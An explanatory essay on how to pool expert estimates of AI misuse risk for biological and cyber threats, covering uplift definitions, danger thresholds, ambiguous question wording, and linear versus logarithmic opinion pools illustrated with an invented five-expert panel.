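# Pooling expert judgments of AI danger when no known answers exist to test the experts

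## What do expert panels on AI danger estimate, and why can they not be checked?

AI developers and governments now ask panels of experts how much harm an AI model could help someone do. Most of the questions concern biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a model might supply knowledge or labour that an attacker would otherwise lack. No test measures this harm directly. Testers can score a model on virology problems or set it to work on a practice computer network, but estimating the yearly chance of an epidemic from those scores takes judgment, and well-informed people's estimates can differ by factors of a hundred or more. The best known of several methods for combining such estimates begins by testing the experts on questions with known answers, but few such questions exist for AI dangers.

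*Uplift* is the increase in someone's ability to cause harm that comes from access to an AI model, measured against a stated alternative such as internet search. The choice of alternative matters because a novice with a chatbot may do far better than a novice with nothing but hardly better than one with a search engine. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) collected the wording that the main AI companies use in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's version uses the tools available in 2021 as the alternative.

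A *danger threshold* is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator must add safeguards or hold back a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. For models past this threshold, the company filters dangerous requests, controls access and keeps looking for ways around both protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A company loses time and usefulness if it wrongly concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, but people could die if it misses a real crossing.

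*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for asking experts to estimate probabilities or quantities and how uncertain those estimates are. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) explain that analysts define the questions, pilot them, train the experts to express beliefs as probabilities, interview them, give them feedback and document the results. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the practice. The attempt revealed large differences between the experts, which raised the problem of how to combine their answers.

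### Harm probabilities, capability levels and verdicts

Some panels estimate the probability of a harm. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the panel's average chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if nobody took new precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than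 a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They add that their figures summarise belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

A panel can also consider the capability level at which risk becomes unacceptable. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered an AI system that increased the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the system would raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it. Setting a threshold also requires someone to decide how much risk is tolerable. On either set of estimates, a regulator who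 accepts a 0.5% annual risk would demand safeguards before a model reached that capability, while one who accepts 2% would not.

The third product is a yes-or-no verdict on a named model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. A verdict is easy to act on, but it leaves out how sure anyone is. Someone who cannot rule something out may think it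 5% or 60% likely.

Experts' answers to one kind of question do not convert easily into answers to another. For example, an expert may agree that a model can coach a novice through making a virus and still think an attack very unlikely, because few people would try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects on these grounds to current company frameworks, which set thresholds for what models can do but not for the resulting risk. Anterola and colleagues would instead derive thresholds for misuse from expected harm.

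### Five experts and a threshold of 1%

In an invented example, five experts estimate the annual chance that a certain model enables a mass-casualty attack, and the danger threshold is 1%. We can try every method of combining judgments on their estimates.

| Expert | Annual chance | Odds | Log-odds | Chance of ten years without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 | 99.9% |
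| B | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | 99.0% |
| C | 0.3% | about 1 to 332 | −5.81 | 97.0% |
| D | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 90.4% |
| E | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 34.9% |

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For rare events the odds nearly equal the probability, so the main change comes from the logarithm, which turns ratios into differences. A's and B's probabilities are only 0.09 percentage points apart, while D's and E's are 9 points apart. In log-odds the two gaps are nearly equal, at 2.30 and 2.40, because in each pair one expert thinks the attack is roughly ten times as likely as the other does.

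E's figure is a thousand times A's. Three of the experts are below the threshold, D is exactly on it and E is far above. The average is 2.3%, which would call for safeguards, but E accounts for 2 of those 2.3 percentage points. The median is 0.3%, which would not call for safeguards. So the decision depends on whether someone uses the average or the median, and we can't tell from the five numbers which expert deserves more trust.

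Real panels do disagree this widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports another Forecasting Research Institute survey, held alongside a laboratory trial of AI help for novices. The middle half of the 77 answers on the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

It is natural to ask which experts are usually right. Part of the answer is *calibration*, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About one in ten of the things a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance happens. But a very cautious expert can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so experts also need *informativeness*, which means narrow ranges. In Colson and Cooke's example, which concerns the share of a population exposed to some hazard, a range of 0.05 to 0.10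 is far more informative than one of 0.03 to 0.90. Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure, from 0.15% to 13%, is not very informative, though it may well be honest. An analyst can see how narrow an expert's ranges are from the answers alone, but must know the truth about at least some of the questions to judge whether the narrowness is justified.

Analysts can combine five experts' answers with a formula, such as an average with a weight for each expert, or the experts can talk, or read one another's reasons, and revise their answers. Colson and Cooke call these mathematical and behavioural combination. Their example of the behavioural kind is the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers and reasoning between rounds. Many studies use both. Saeri and colleagues, for example, ran three Delphi rounds and then averaged the answers, which still differed.

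### Why seed questions are missing

A *seed question*, or calibration question, comes from the experts' own field and has an answer that the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not. Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage done by species that ships had carried into the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions about quantities such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, which government reports published only later. The analysts wanted to know what those quantities would have been if the lakes had never opened to ocean shipping. Nobody could observe that, but official statistics included closely related quantities every year.

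A short list of such questions can expose a poor judge of uncertainty. An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities should expect about one true value to fall outside its range. If the ranges are sound, the probability of three or more misses is 0.07, and of five or more only 0.002. The questions have to be close to the real subject, because experts do no better than other people on almanac questions like the population of Venice, and their scores on them do not predict how well they judge matters in their field.

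AI dangers mostly lack close relatives, most obviously because the events are rare. As the last column of the table shows, a decade without an attack would reveal little, because A expects one with near certainty but D also gives it a 90% chance. If the annual chances stayed fixed, it would take about 300 attack-free years before the record favoured A over D by twenty to one. An attack would separate the two much faster, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent the first attack. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking predictions of rare events like bioterrorism against the past yields little information.

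Uplift is also a counterfactual. If investigators recovered every exchange between an attacker and a model after an attack, they would know what the attacker did with the model's help but not what the attacker would have managed without it. A controlled trial can supply that comparison for a laboratory skill, but not for an attack. Murray and colleagues accordingly find very little data on harm that anyone can trace to AI, so they turn to elicitation.

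Attackers also learn, and Anthropic cites "continually adaptive attackers" in declining to guarantee that its protections will always meet its own standard. An analyst could ask experts how often people got past a certain filter last year and check their estimates against the true figure, but that figure would describe people who had not yet worked out how the filter behaves. Colson and Cooke note that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. If that holds for terrorism, better tests would not help, because the experts would have no predictive skill to measure.

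AI models also change within months. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match the top virology team after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Such forecasts can be checked, but they concern capability, and the results date quickly. A seed question about one generation of models may be a poor guide to who understands the next. Anthropic cites the pace of development when it declines to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

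Finally, some of the relevant results are secret. Righetti notes that public reviews of gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, try to redact which published findings are most worrying. An analyst with access to this material could perhaps write excellent seed questions but might not be able to publish them. Colson and Cooke point out that outsiders will reject weights based on questions they do not find relevant.

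### Cyberattacks leave records and biological attacks hardly any

These obstacles are more serious for some dangers than for others. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from an attack as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm when it does. For cyberattacks, all three can be estimated partly from observation. There are decades of breach reports and public catalogues of software flaws, and in 2024 the FBI logged 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in reported losses. Analysts can also stage attacks. On one simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two. An analyst could ask experts to predict such a result before its release and use it as a seed question.

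Still, reported losses are a small part of the total, and the global estimate that Anterola and colleagues rely on, about $500 billion a year, has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Breach reports also don't show what AI added. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study built on estimates from cyber experts, found that opinions on uplift varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, than for the probabilities of success. Incident data can show who understands ordinary cybercrime, but it is a guess that the same people are also good at judging uplift.

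For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues find no observed value for any of the three terms. Sophisticated attacks have a modern base rate of "effectively zero", nobody has observed a whole attack of that kind succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. They conclude that elicitation can refine the estimates and put ranges around them, but that nothing can validate the estimates against attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, because thirty years without an attack are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual chance as high as 9.5%. That would narrowly exclude E's estimate and no others, and E could fairly reply that those thirty years came before the model.

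## Are the experts answering the same question?

Expert E's 10% is a hundred times Expert B's 0.1%, but the two may not disagree if they have different events in mind. No pooling formula can detect this, because pooling formulas combine all five figures as if they answered one question. An analyst should therefore find out how much of the gap comes from the wording before pooling the figures. For AI dangers, the wording could account for much of the gap, since "uplift" can mean many things.

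### What "uplift" leaves open

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers on human performance use "uplift" for any measurable gain. An "uplift study" might therefore be about office work. Even if all the experts have harmful abilities in mind, several details of the question are still unspecified.

Experts may differ on whose ability they should consider. In the company thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's wording for biological threats refers to novices, Anthropic's refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which seems to be more about money than knowledge. The baseline for comparison also varies. OpenAI's biological threshold includes one but its cyber thresholds don't, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without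 generative AI.

An estimate of uplift also depends on which steps of an attack it covers. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing the planning from 10% to 80%, and the chance of then completing all the later steps is 0.1%. The uplift in planning is 70 percentage points, but the chance of success for the whole attack rises by only 0.07 points, from 0.01% to 0.08%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) ties the choice of outcome to the kind of attacker. For an unskilled person working alone with few resources, for example, finishing a protocol with limited equipment might count as uplift.

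Experts may also assume different safeguards. In an illustrative calculation with parameters they chose themselves, Anterola and colleagues find that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Two experts could therefore give figures almost seventyfold apart for the same model if only one of them assumed such controls.

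Finally, experts can report uplift as a ratio or a difference. Say B and D agree that 1% of graduates would complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 3% with the model. B reports an uplift of two percentage points and D reports a threefold uplift. D sounds more alarmed, though they agree on every fact. Expected harm depends on the difference and the number of attempts. In this example, the model would raise the expected number of successes in a hundred attempts from one to three. If the rates were 0.01% and 0.03%, the uplift would still be threefold, but the model would add only 0.02 expected successes per hundred attempts. The ratio is more useful for scaling up an existing estimate of the danger without AI.

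The choice can even reverse a ranking. Righetti estimated what share of each of three groups could make a known virus in a laboratory, before and after AI reached the scenario's capability level. The last three columns follow from those estimates.

| Group | Before | After | Ratio | Difference | Additional people able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs (150,000) | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 30,000 |
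| Science and engineering graduates (20 million) | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points | 2 million |
| Others (200 million) | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 1.8 million |

The PhDs gain the most by difference and the least by ratio. One expert could therefore use this table to say that AI mainly helps specialists, and another could use it to say that AI mainly helps everybody else. Asking for the two success rates without using the word "uplift" is safer, since anyone can then calculate the difference or the ratio. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison in trials.

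### Could a clairvoyant answer it?

Decision analysts check a question with the *clarity test*. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen but will not guess what anyone means. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification.

The clairvoyant could not answer the invented panel's question, about the annual chance that a model "enables a mass-casualty attack", without first asking how many casualties count. California's AI law, as Anterola and colleagues report, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Righetti counts an epidemic if it causes at least 10,000 deaths, and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about more than 100,000. The clairvoyant would also have to ask what "enables" means. It could mean only that the attacker used the model, or that the attack would have failed without it.

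That second ambiguity could decide whether the panel's average exceeds the danger threshold. Suppose E counted every attack in which the attacker consulted the model, and believes that one in ten of those would have failed without it. E's answer to the stricter question is then 1%, the same as D's. The panel's average falls from 2.3%, above the threshold, to 0.5%, below it, without any new evidence about AI or attackers.

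The stricter question is hard to answer because it requires knowing not only what will happen but also what would have happened otherwise. An analyst can address this by asking experts for two probabilities, one if the developer releases the model and one if it does not, and taking the difference.

Knowing what kind of fault a question has makes it easier to fix. Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002), in *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, separate uncertainty about facts from *linguistic uncertainty*, which comes from language. Their kinds of linguistic uncertainty carry over easily from ecology. A term is ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "uplift" does, and vague if it has borderline cases, as "significant help" does. Its meaning may also depend on unstated context, so that a "large" outbreak means one thing to a hospital and another to a pandemic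 forecaster. A question can be underspecified, as when it asks about an attack "in the coming years". And a technical term may have no settled use for new cases, which could happen to "AI model" as developers build systems out of many models. A sentence of explanation fixes most of these faults. Vagueness is harder to fix because somebody has to draw a line, and any exact line will be partly arbitrary.

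### Taking the disputed word away

The clarity test catches faults in a question before anyone answers it. If two experts are already arguing, a method from philosophy can show whether they are arguing about a word. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means (*Verbal Disputes*, 2011). He borrows William James's example of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes "round" the squirrel.

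In Chalmers's test, the parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that would settle the original dispute if it were settled. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, they were probably arguing about the word. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that no others can express the disagreement, such as the only moral term in a language, but "uplift" is hardly that basic.

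Suppose D says that a model gives dangerous uplift and B denies it. The analyst bars the word "uplift" and asks each of them what share of graduates would succeed with the model, what share would succeed without it, and how many would try. If their numbers match, they disagreed only about what the word means. If B expects 1.2% to succeed with the model and D expects 3%, they have a factual disagreement that a trial might settle. When each side insists on its own definition, Chalmers suggests numbering the definitions. The analyst can define uplift₁ as the gain over 2021 tools and uplift₂ as the gain over models already on sale, and ask both experts about both.

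Many disputes are partly verbal, and experts can also seem to agree only because they use the same words differently. Two experts may both answer 1% while one means all attacks that involve the model and the other means only those that depend on it. An analyst is unlikely to investigate, because matching figures seem to need no explanation. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed statement, miss some merely verbal disputes. Experts may therefore still misunderstand each other even when a word passes the test.

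### A ransom of $550,000 or $165,000

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) traced a large gap between panels to a single ambiguity. They put the ransomware questions from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to panels of language models. Each panel had five members, all running on the same model (GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1) but assigned different backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The model panels came close to the human experts on most of the probabilities. However, they started at about a third of the human figure for the size of the ransom in the scenario with the least capable AI.

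The worksheet listed a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The task was to estimate the average ransom across successful attacks. That could mean the average among victims who pay, $550,000, or the average among all victims, which is 30% of that, or $165,000. The human experts took the first reading, and four of the five members of each model panel took the second. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the task to specify that the average covered only victims who pay, and all ten model panel members started within 6% of $550,000.

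| Panel (first-round median) | Least capable AI: original wording | Reworded | Most capable AI: original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine human experts | $550,000 | – | $750,000 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | $180,000 | $575,000 | $220,000 | $700,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $175,000 | $575,000 | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

The misreading would have made the risk model underestimate losses, because the model accounts for the chance of payment separately. Multiplying by 30% twice gives an expected loss of about $50,000 per attack instead of $165,000.

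The ambiguity also hid a difference between the Opus panel and the humans. Under the original wording, the panel's estimate for the most capable AI was $575,000, fairly close to the humans' $750,000, but only because the panel's low starting estimate partly offset its steep rise. After the rewording, the panel's estimate was a third higher than the humans'. Lorenz and Fritz attribute the remaining gap to a belief about uplift, as two of the panel's five members thought that very capable AI would push ransoms as high as $1.4 million.

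The panels' written reasons did not always reveal the cause. GPT-5.1's included the multiplication by 30%, but Opus 4.1's mentioned only things like "modest increases". The $165,000 figure appeared only in the reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before its answer. Discussion made matters worse, because the one Opus member that had started from $550,000 then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. If this happens among people as well, the question's wording needs fixing before experts see each other's answers. Human panels do have the underlying problem. Respondents to an Anthropic staff survey had different thresholds in mind, and participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring forecasting survey, misread a question.

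Some gaps have no such explanation. The human and model panels estimated how many criminal actors there would be with the most capable AI, compared with 10 without AI. The final medians were 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. Both model panels named the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but differed over how much growth those limits would allow. Lorenz and Fritz could not find the reason in the written rationales.

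### Which parameters carry the disagreement?

Once the experts are answering the same question, an analyst can break it into parts to see where their answers diverge. The *Review of SEE guidelines*, which covers advice on structured expert elicitation, lists several guidelines that suggest breaking questions down to make the experts' task easier.

Righetti's model of an epidemic started by a lone attacker multiplies six quantities:

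1. the number of people with a given education and enough money;
2. the chance that such a person could make a known virus in a laboratory;
3. the chance that they could also overcome practical obstacles, including law enforcement;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic;
6. the deaths if it does.

The first five parameters give the expected number of epidemics a year, which for rare events is close to the chance of at least one. Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of people, where there are education statistics, and for the deaths, where there are records of natural pandemics. According to the table of parameters, experts disagree about two of the others, laboratory success and the share who would try. Trials can help estimate laboratory success, and Righetti thinks national security agencies may have private data on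 the share who would try. Some of the model's eleven reviewers gave ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap.

Suppose E has read the stricter wording and still says 10%, and B and E both fill in the first five parameters for science graduates. These figures are invented.

| Parameter | B | E | E's figure divided by B's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 million | 20 million | 1 | 0% |
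| Laboratory success | 2% | 10% | 5 | 35% |
| Overcoming obstacles | 25% | 25% | 1 | 0% |
| Would try in a year | 0.05 per million | 0.5 per million | 10 | 50% |
| Growth into an epidemic | 20% | 40% | 2 | 15% |
| Product | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 100% |

Because the parameters multiply, their logarithms add, so each parameter accounts for a definite share of the gap. For laboratory success the share is log 5 / log 100, or 35%. (Righetti's full model adds up three groups of people, so its split is exact only within each group.) Half the gap comes from how many people would try, which laboratory trials don't measure. A trial showing that B was right about laboratory success would lower E's estimate to 2%, and one showing that E was right would raise B's to 0.5%, so in both cases they would remain on opposite sides of the 1% threshold.

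A breakdown can also show what an expert has included in a single number. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises skill and also doubles the share of people outside the PhD group who would try. Without that doubling, Righetti's central values give an annual chance about 40% lower. An expert who takes "uplift" to mean skill alone would leave out the doubling and appear more optimistic than Righetti, even if the two agreed about everything else.

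The parameters need clear definitions as well. Righetti counts someone as trying only after roughly a month of effort. An expert who counted every half-hearted start would give a higher share of people who try and a lower success rate, but multiplying the two might give the same result. Someone comparing the parameters one by one would then see two disagreements that don't exist.

### When the definition is what people disagree about

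Chalmers warns that words sometimes matter, as when a court must decide whether an act was murder. The wording of danger thresholds matters too, because a company's duties depend on whether its model falls under it. Suppose everyone agrees that 1% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 2.8% with the models already on sale and 3% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2 percentage points compared with 2021 tools and 0.2 compared with current models. By Chalmers's test no factual dispute is left, but people can still disagree about which comparison should govern. Using 2021 tools holds a company responsible for danger that its rivals have already created. If each model is compared with those already on sale, ten successive releases could add 0.2 points each without any of them looking serious. An analyst who writes "compared with existing models" into the question will get agreement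 on 0.2, but the experts may not have noticed that this wording is a policy choice.

Experts can also answer a question exactly as worded and miss what the company wants to know. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, which considers the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote that the threshold's wording about "significant help", taken at face value, already applied to many models. But the company called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks it was worried about, and expected to revise the text. Experts who answered the literal question could have agreed perfectly and told Anthropic little that it wanted to know. However, a company that can set aside the literal reading of its own threshold has much freedom to decide when it has crossed it.

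In the example of the novices, the experts can estimate all three success rates, so the analyst does not have to pick a comparison. Whoever sets the threshold can then choose between 2 points and 0.2 and defend the choice.

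## Should probabilities that differ a thousandfold be averaged directly or on a log scale?

Once the experts agree on what the question means, any remaining disagreement is about the world, and someone has to combine their answers into one. Among panels on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians, while Saeri and colleagues reported averages. The choice hardly matters when the answers fall between 30% and 70%, but it matters a great deal when they are as far apart as the invented panel's.

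### Three rules on one panel

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. If the n experts give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and add up to 1, then

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, each weight is 1/n and the linear pool is the ordinary average.

The *logarithmic pool*, or log pool, is the normalised weighted geometric mean. For each possible outcome, the analyst raises every expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. The analyst then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If the only outcomes are "attack" and "no attack", the same rule is simpler in odds. Writing o₁ to oₙ for the experts' odds,

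pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

The log pool is the *geometric mean of odds*. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log of the pooled odds is the average of the experts' log-odds. The *median* is the middle answer when the experts' answers are sorted by size.

The panel's log-odds average about −5.74, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 312, or 0.32%. The table shows all three equally weighted pools and how they change when one expert's estimate changes.

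| Rule | All five experts | Without E | A says 0.0001% instead of 0.01% | E says 20% instead of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.28% | 0.35% | 2.28% | 4.28% |
| Log pool | 0.32% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Only the linear pool exceeds the 1% threshold, because of E's estimate. Lowering A's estimate from one in ten thousand to one in a million reduces the linear pool by only 0.002 percentage points. In the log pool only ratios matter, so the same hundredfold cut divides the pooled odds by the fifth root of 100, about 2.5, which is roughly the effect of removing E from the panel.

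Neither the change in A's forecast nor the change in E's moves the median, and E could say 90% without moving it. With an even number of experts, the median is an average of the two middle answers, so the choice of scale matters again. If E leaves, the middle answers are 0.1% and 0.3%, whose arithmetic mean is 0.2% and whose geometric mean is 0.17%. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes a compromise of discarding the lowest and highest forecasts and averaging the rest, which gives 0.47% for the full panel.

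If A answers zero, the log pool gives zero whatever the others think, because it multiplies the experts' probabilities together. Likewise, if one expert answers 100%, the pooled probability is 100%. If one expert says 0% and another 100%, the rule gives no result. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore define it only for experts who give every possibility a probability above zero. Analysts can also replace zeros with a small floor. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, used a floor of one in 10,000 for individual forecasts. But the result then depends on the floor. If A answers zero, a floor of one in 10,000 gives a pooled probability of 0.32%, one in a million gives 0.13%, and one in ten billion gives 0.02%.

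### Adding routes, multiplying steps and updating on news

One way to choose between the rules is to list the properties a good rule should have and check which rules have them. *Eventwise independence* means the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. *Unanimity preservation* means that if all the experts hold the same opinions, the pool matches them. As Dietrich and List recount, Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools have both properties.

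Suppose an attack must be either biological or digital. The pooled chance of an attack must then equal the pooled chance of a biological attack plus the pooled chance of a digital one. If each pooled figure depends only on the experts' figures for the same event, the analyst must get the same result whether she adds or pools first. Among rules that never produce negative probabilities, only weighted sums meet this condition, and the weights must add up to 1 so that the pooled figure matches the experts' figure when they all agree.

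McConway also showed that eventwise independence is equivalent to *marginalisation*, which requires an event's pooled probability to stay the same whether or not the analyst divides the question into finer categories. The log pool fails this requirement, sometimes badly. Suppose one expert gives a biological attack 1% and a digital attack 0.01%, and a second expert gives the reverse. Both put the total at 1.01%, just over the threshold, so a log pool of the totals is also 1.01%. But if the analyst pools each kind of attack separately, each comes to 0.1% and the total is only 0.2%. The experts disagree only about where the danger comes from, yet pooling the attacks separately cuts the estimated total to about a fifth. The linear pool gives 1.01% either way.

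*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, makes the same objection using three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives every event 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. An analyst can rescale each figure to a third, but then the first event's probability depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

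Averaging on a log scale gives consistent results when estimates are multiplied. When B and E broke their estimates into five parameters, the products were 0.1% and 10%, which average 5.05%. If the analyst instead averages each parameter and then multiplies, the result is 2.5%. With geometric means, both methods give 1%. Risk models for AI usually multiply the steps along each route to harm, which is a reason to average on a log scale, and add up the separate routes, which is a reason to average directly.

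Linear pooling can also give different results depending on whether the experts update on shared evidence before the analyst pools their opinions or the analyst pools first and updates the result. A rule is *externally Bayesian* if the order makes no difference, and Genest (1984) showed that log pools have this property. Suppose investigators find evidence that every expert considers ten times as likely in a year with an attack as in a year without one. Each expert's odds rise tenfold. Since the weights add up to 1, the geometric mean of the odds also rises tenfold, and the log pool goes from 0.32% to 3.1% in either order. The linear pool gives 18.9% if the analyst pools first and 13.2% if the experts update first. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone could steer the result by choosing when to disclose evidence.

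The linear pool can be defended, however, because the inconsistency comes from holding the experts' weights fixed. E gave the discovery nearly twice the probability that A did, so the discovery is also evidence that E understands the danger better. If the analyst adjusts each expert's weight in proportion to the probability that the expert gave the discovery, E's weight rises from 20% to about 32%, and the linear pool gives 18.9% in both orders.

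Only a rule that gives one expert all the weight has all these properties. Eventwise independence and unanimity leave only linear pools, and other linear pools with fixed weights are not externally Bayesian. Genest and Zidek compared the two families on such grounds in their 1986 review. External Bayesianity and unanimity do not single out the log pool in the same way. Dietrich and List note that they allow other rules too, and that the extra assumptions needed to exclude those rules are technical and not compelling in themselves.

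### Why averages are underconfident and what extremizing does

Even unanimity preservation is doubtful if the experts have different information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip and forecast the next. An expert who has seen heads should say 2/3. That is also the right pooled answer if both saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips and both were heads, the right answer is 3/4. Likewise, two experts who saw separate tails will both say 1/3 when the right answer is 1/4.

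Both experts in this example are perfectly calibrated, but their average is not. With separate flips, the coin lands heads three times in four when their average is 2/3. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too far from certainty, provided more than one expert has weight. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that each expert starts from common background information and moves away from it on private evidence. Averaging their forecasts counts the background once per expert, when it should count only once.

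The theorem assumes calibrated experts. Hora showed in 2004 that averaging can improve calibration when experts are overconfident, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Without seed questions, an analyst of AI dangers doesn't know whether the panel is calibrated or overconfident.

*Extremizing* means moving a pooled forecast further from a starting point, to make up for evidence that the experts did not share. On the log-odds scale the formula is

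new log-odds = b + d × (pooled log-odds − b),

where b is the log-odds of the starting point and d is a factor greater than 1. Baron and colleagues (2014), whom Lichtendahl and colleagues quote, argue that if every forecaster says 60% on different information, somebody who knew this could be much more confident than 60%. Satopää and colleagues (2014) estimated the factor from geopolitical forecasts, and *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion, gives their range as 1.161 to 3.921.

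Many versions of extremizing start from 50%, where b is zero, so the analyst just raises the odds to the power d. This lowers the probability of a rare event even further. Across the range of d that Satopää and colleagues found, the panel's 0.32% becomes anything from 0.13% to about one in six billion, and the lower figure is nowhere near any panel member's estimate.

Lichtendahl and colleagues measure instead from the base rate that everyone accepted before seeing their own evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about one day in ten. A forecast of 30% for rain there is already a bold one, and extremizing should raise it, though it is below 50%. The panel's log pool shows how much depends on the starting point:

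| Factor d | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremizing) | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 1.73 | 0.005% | 0.14% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.02% |

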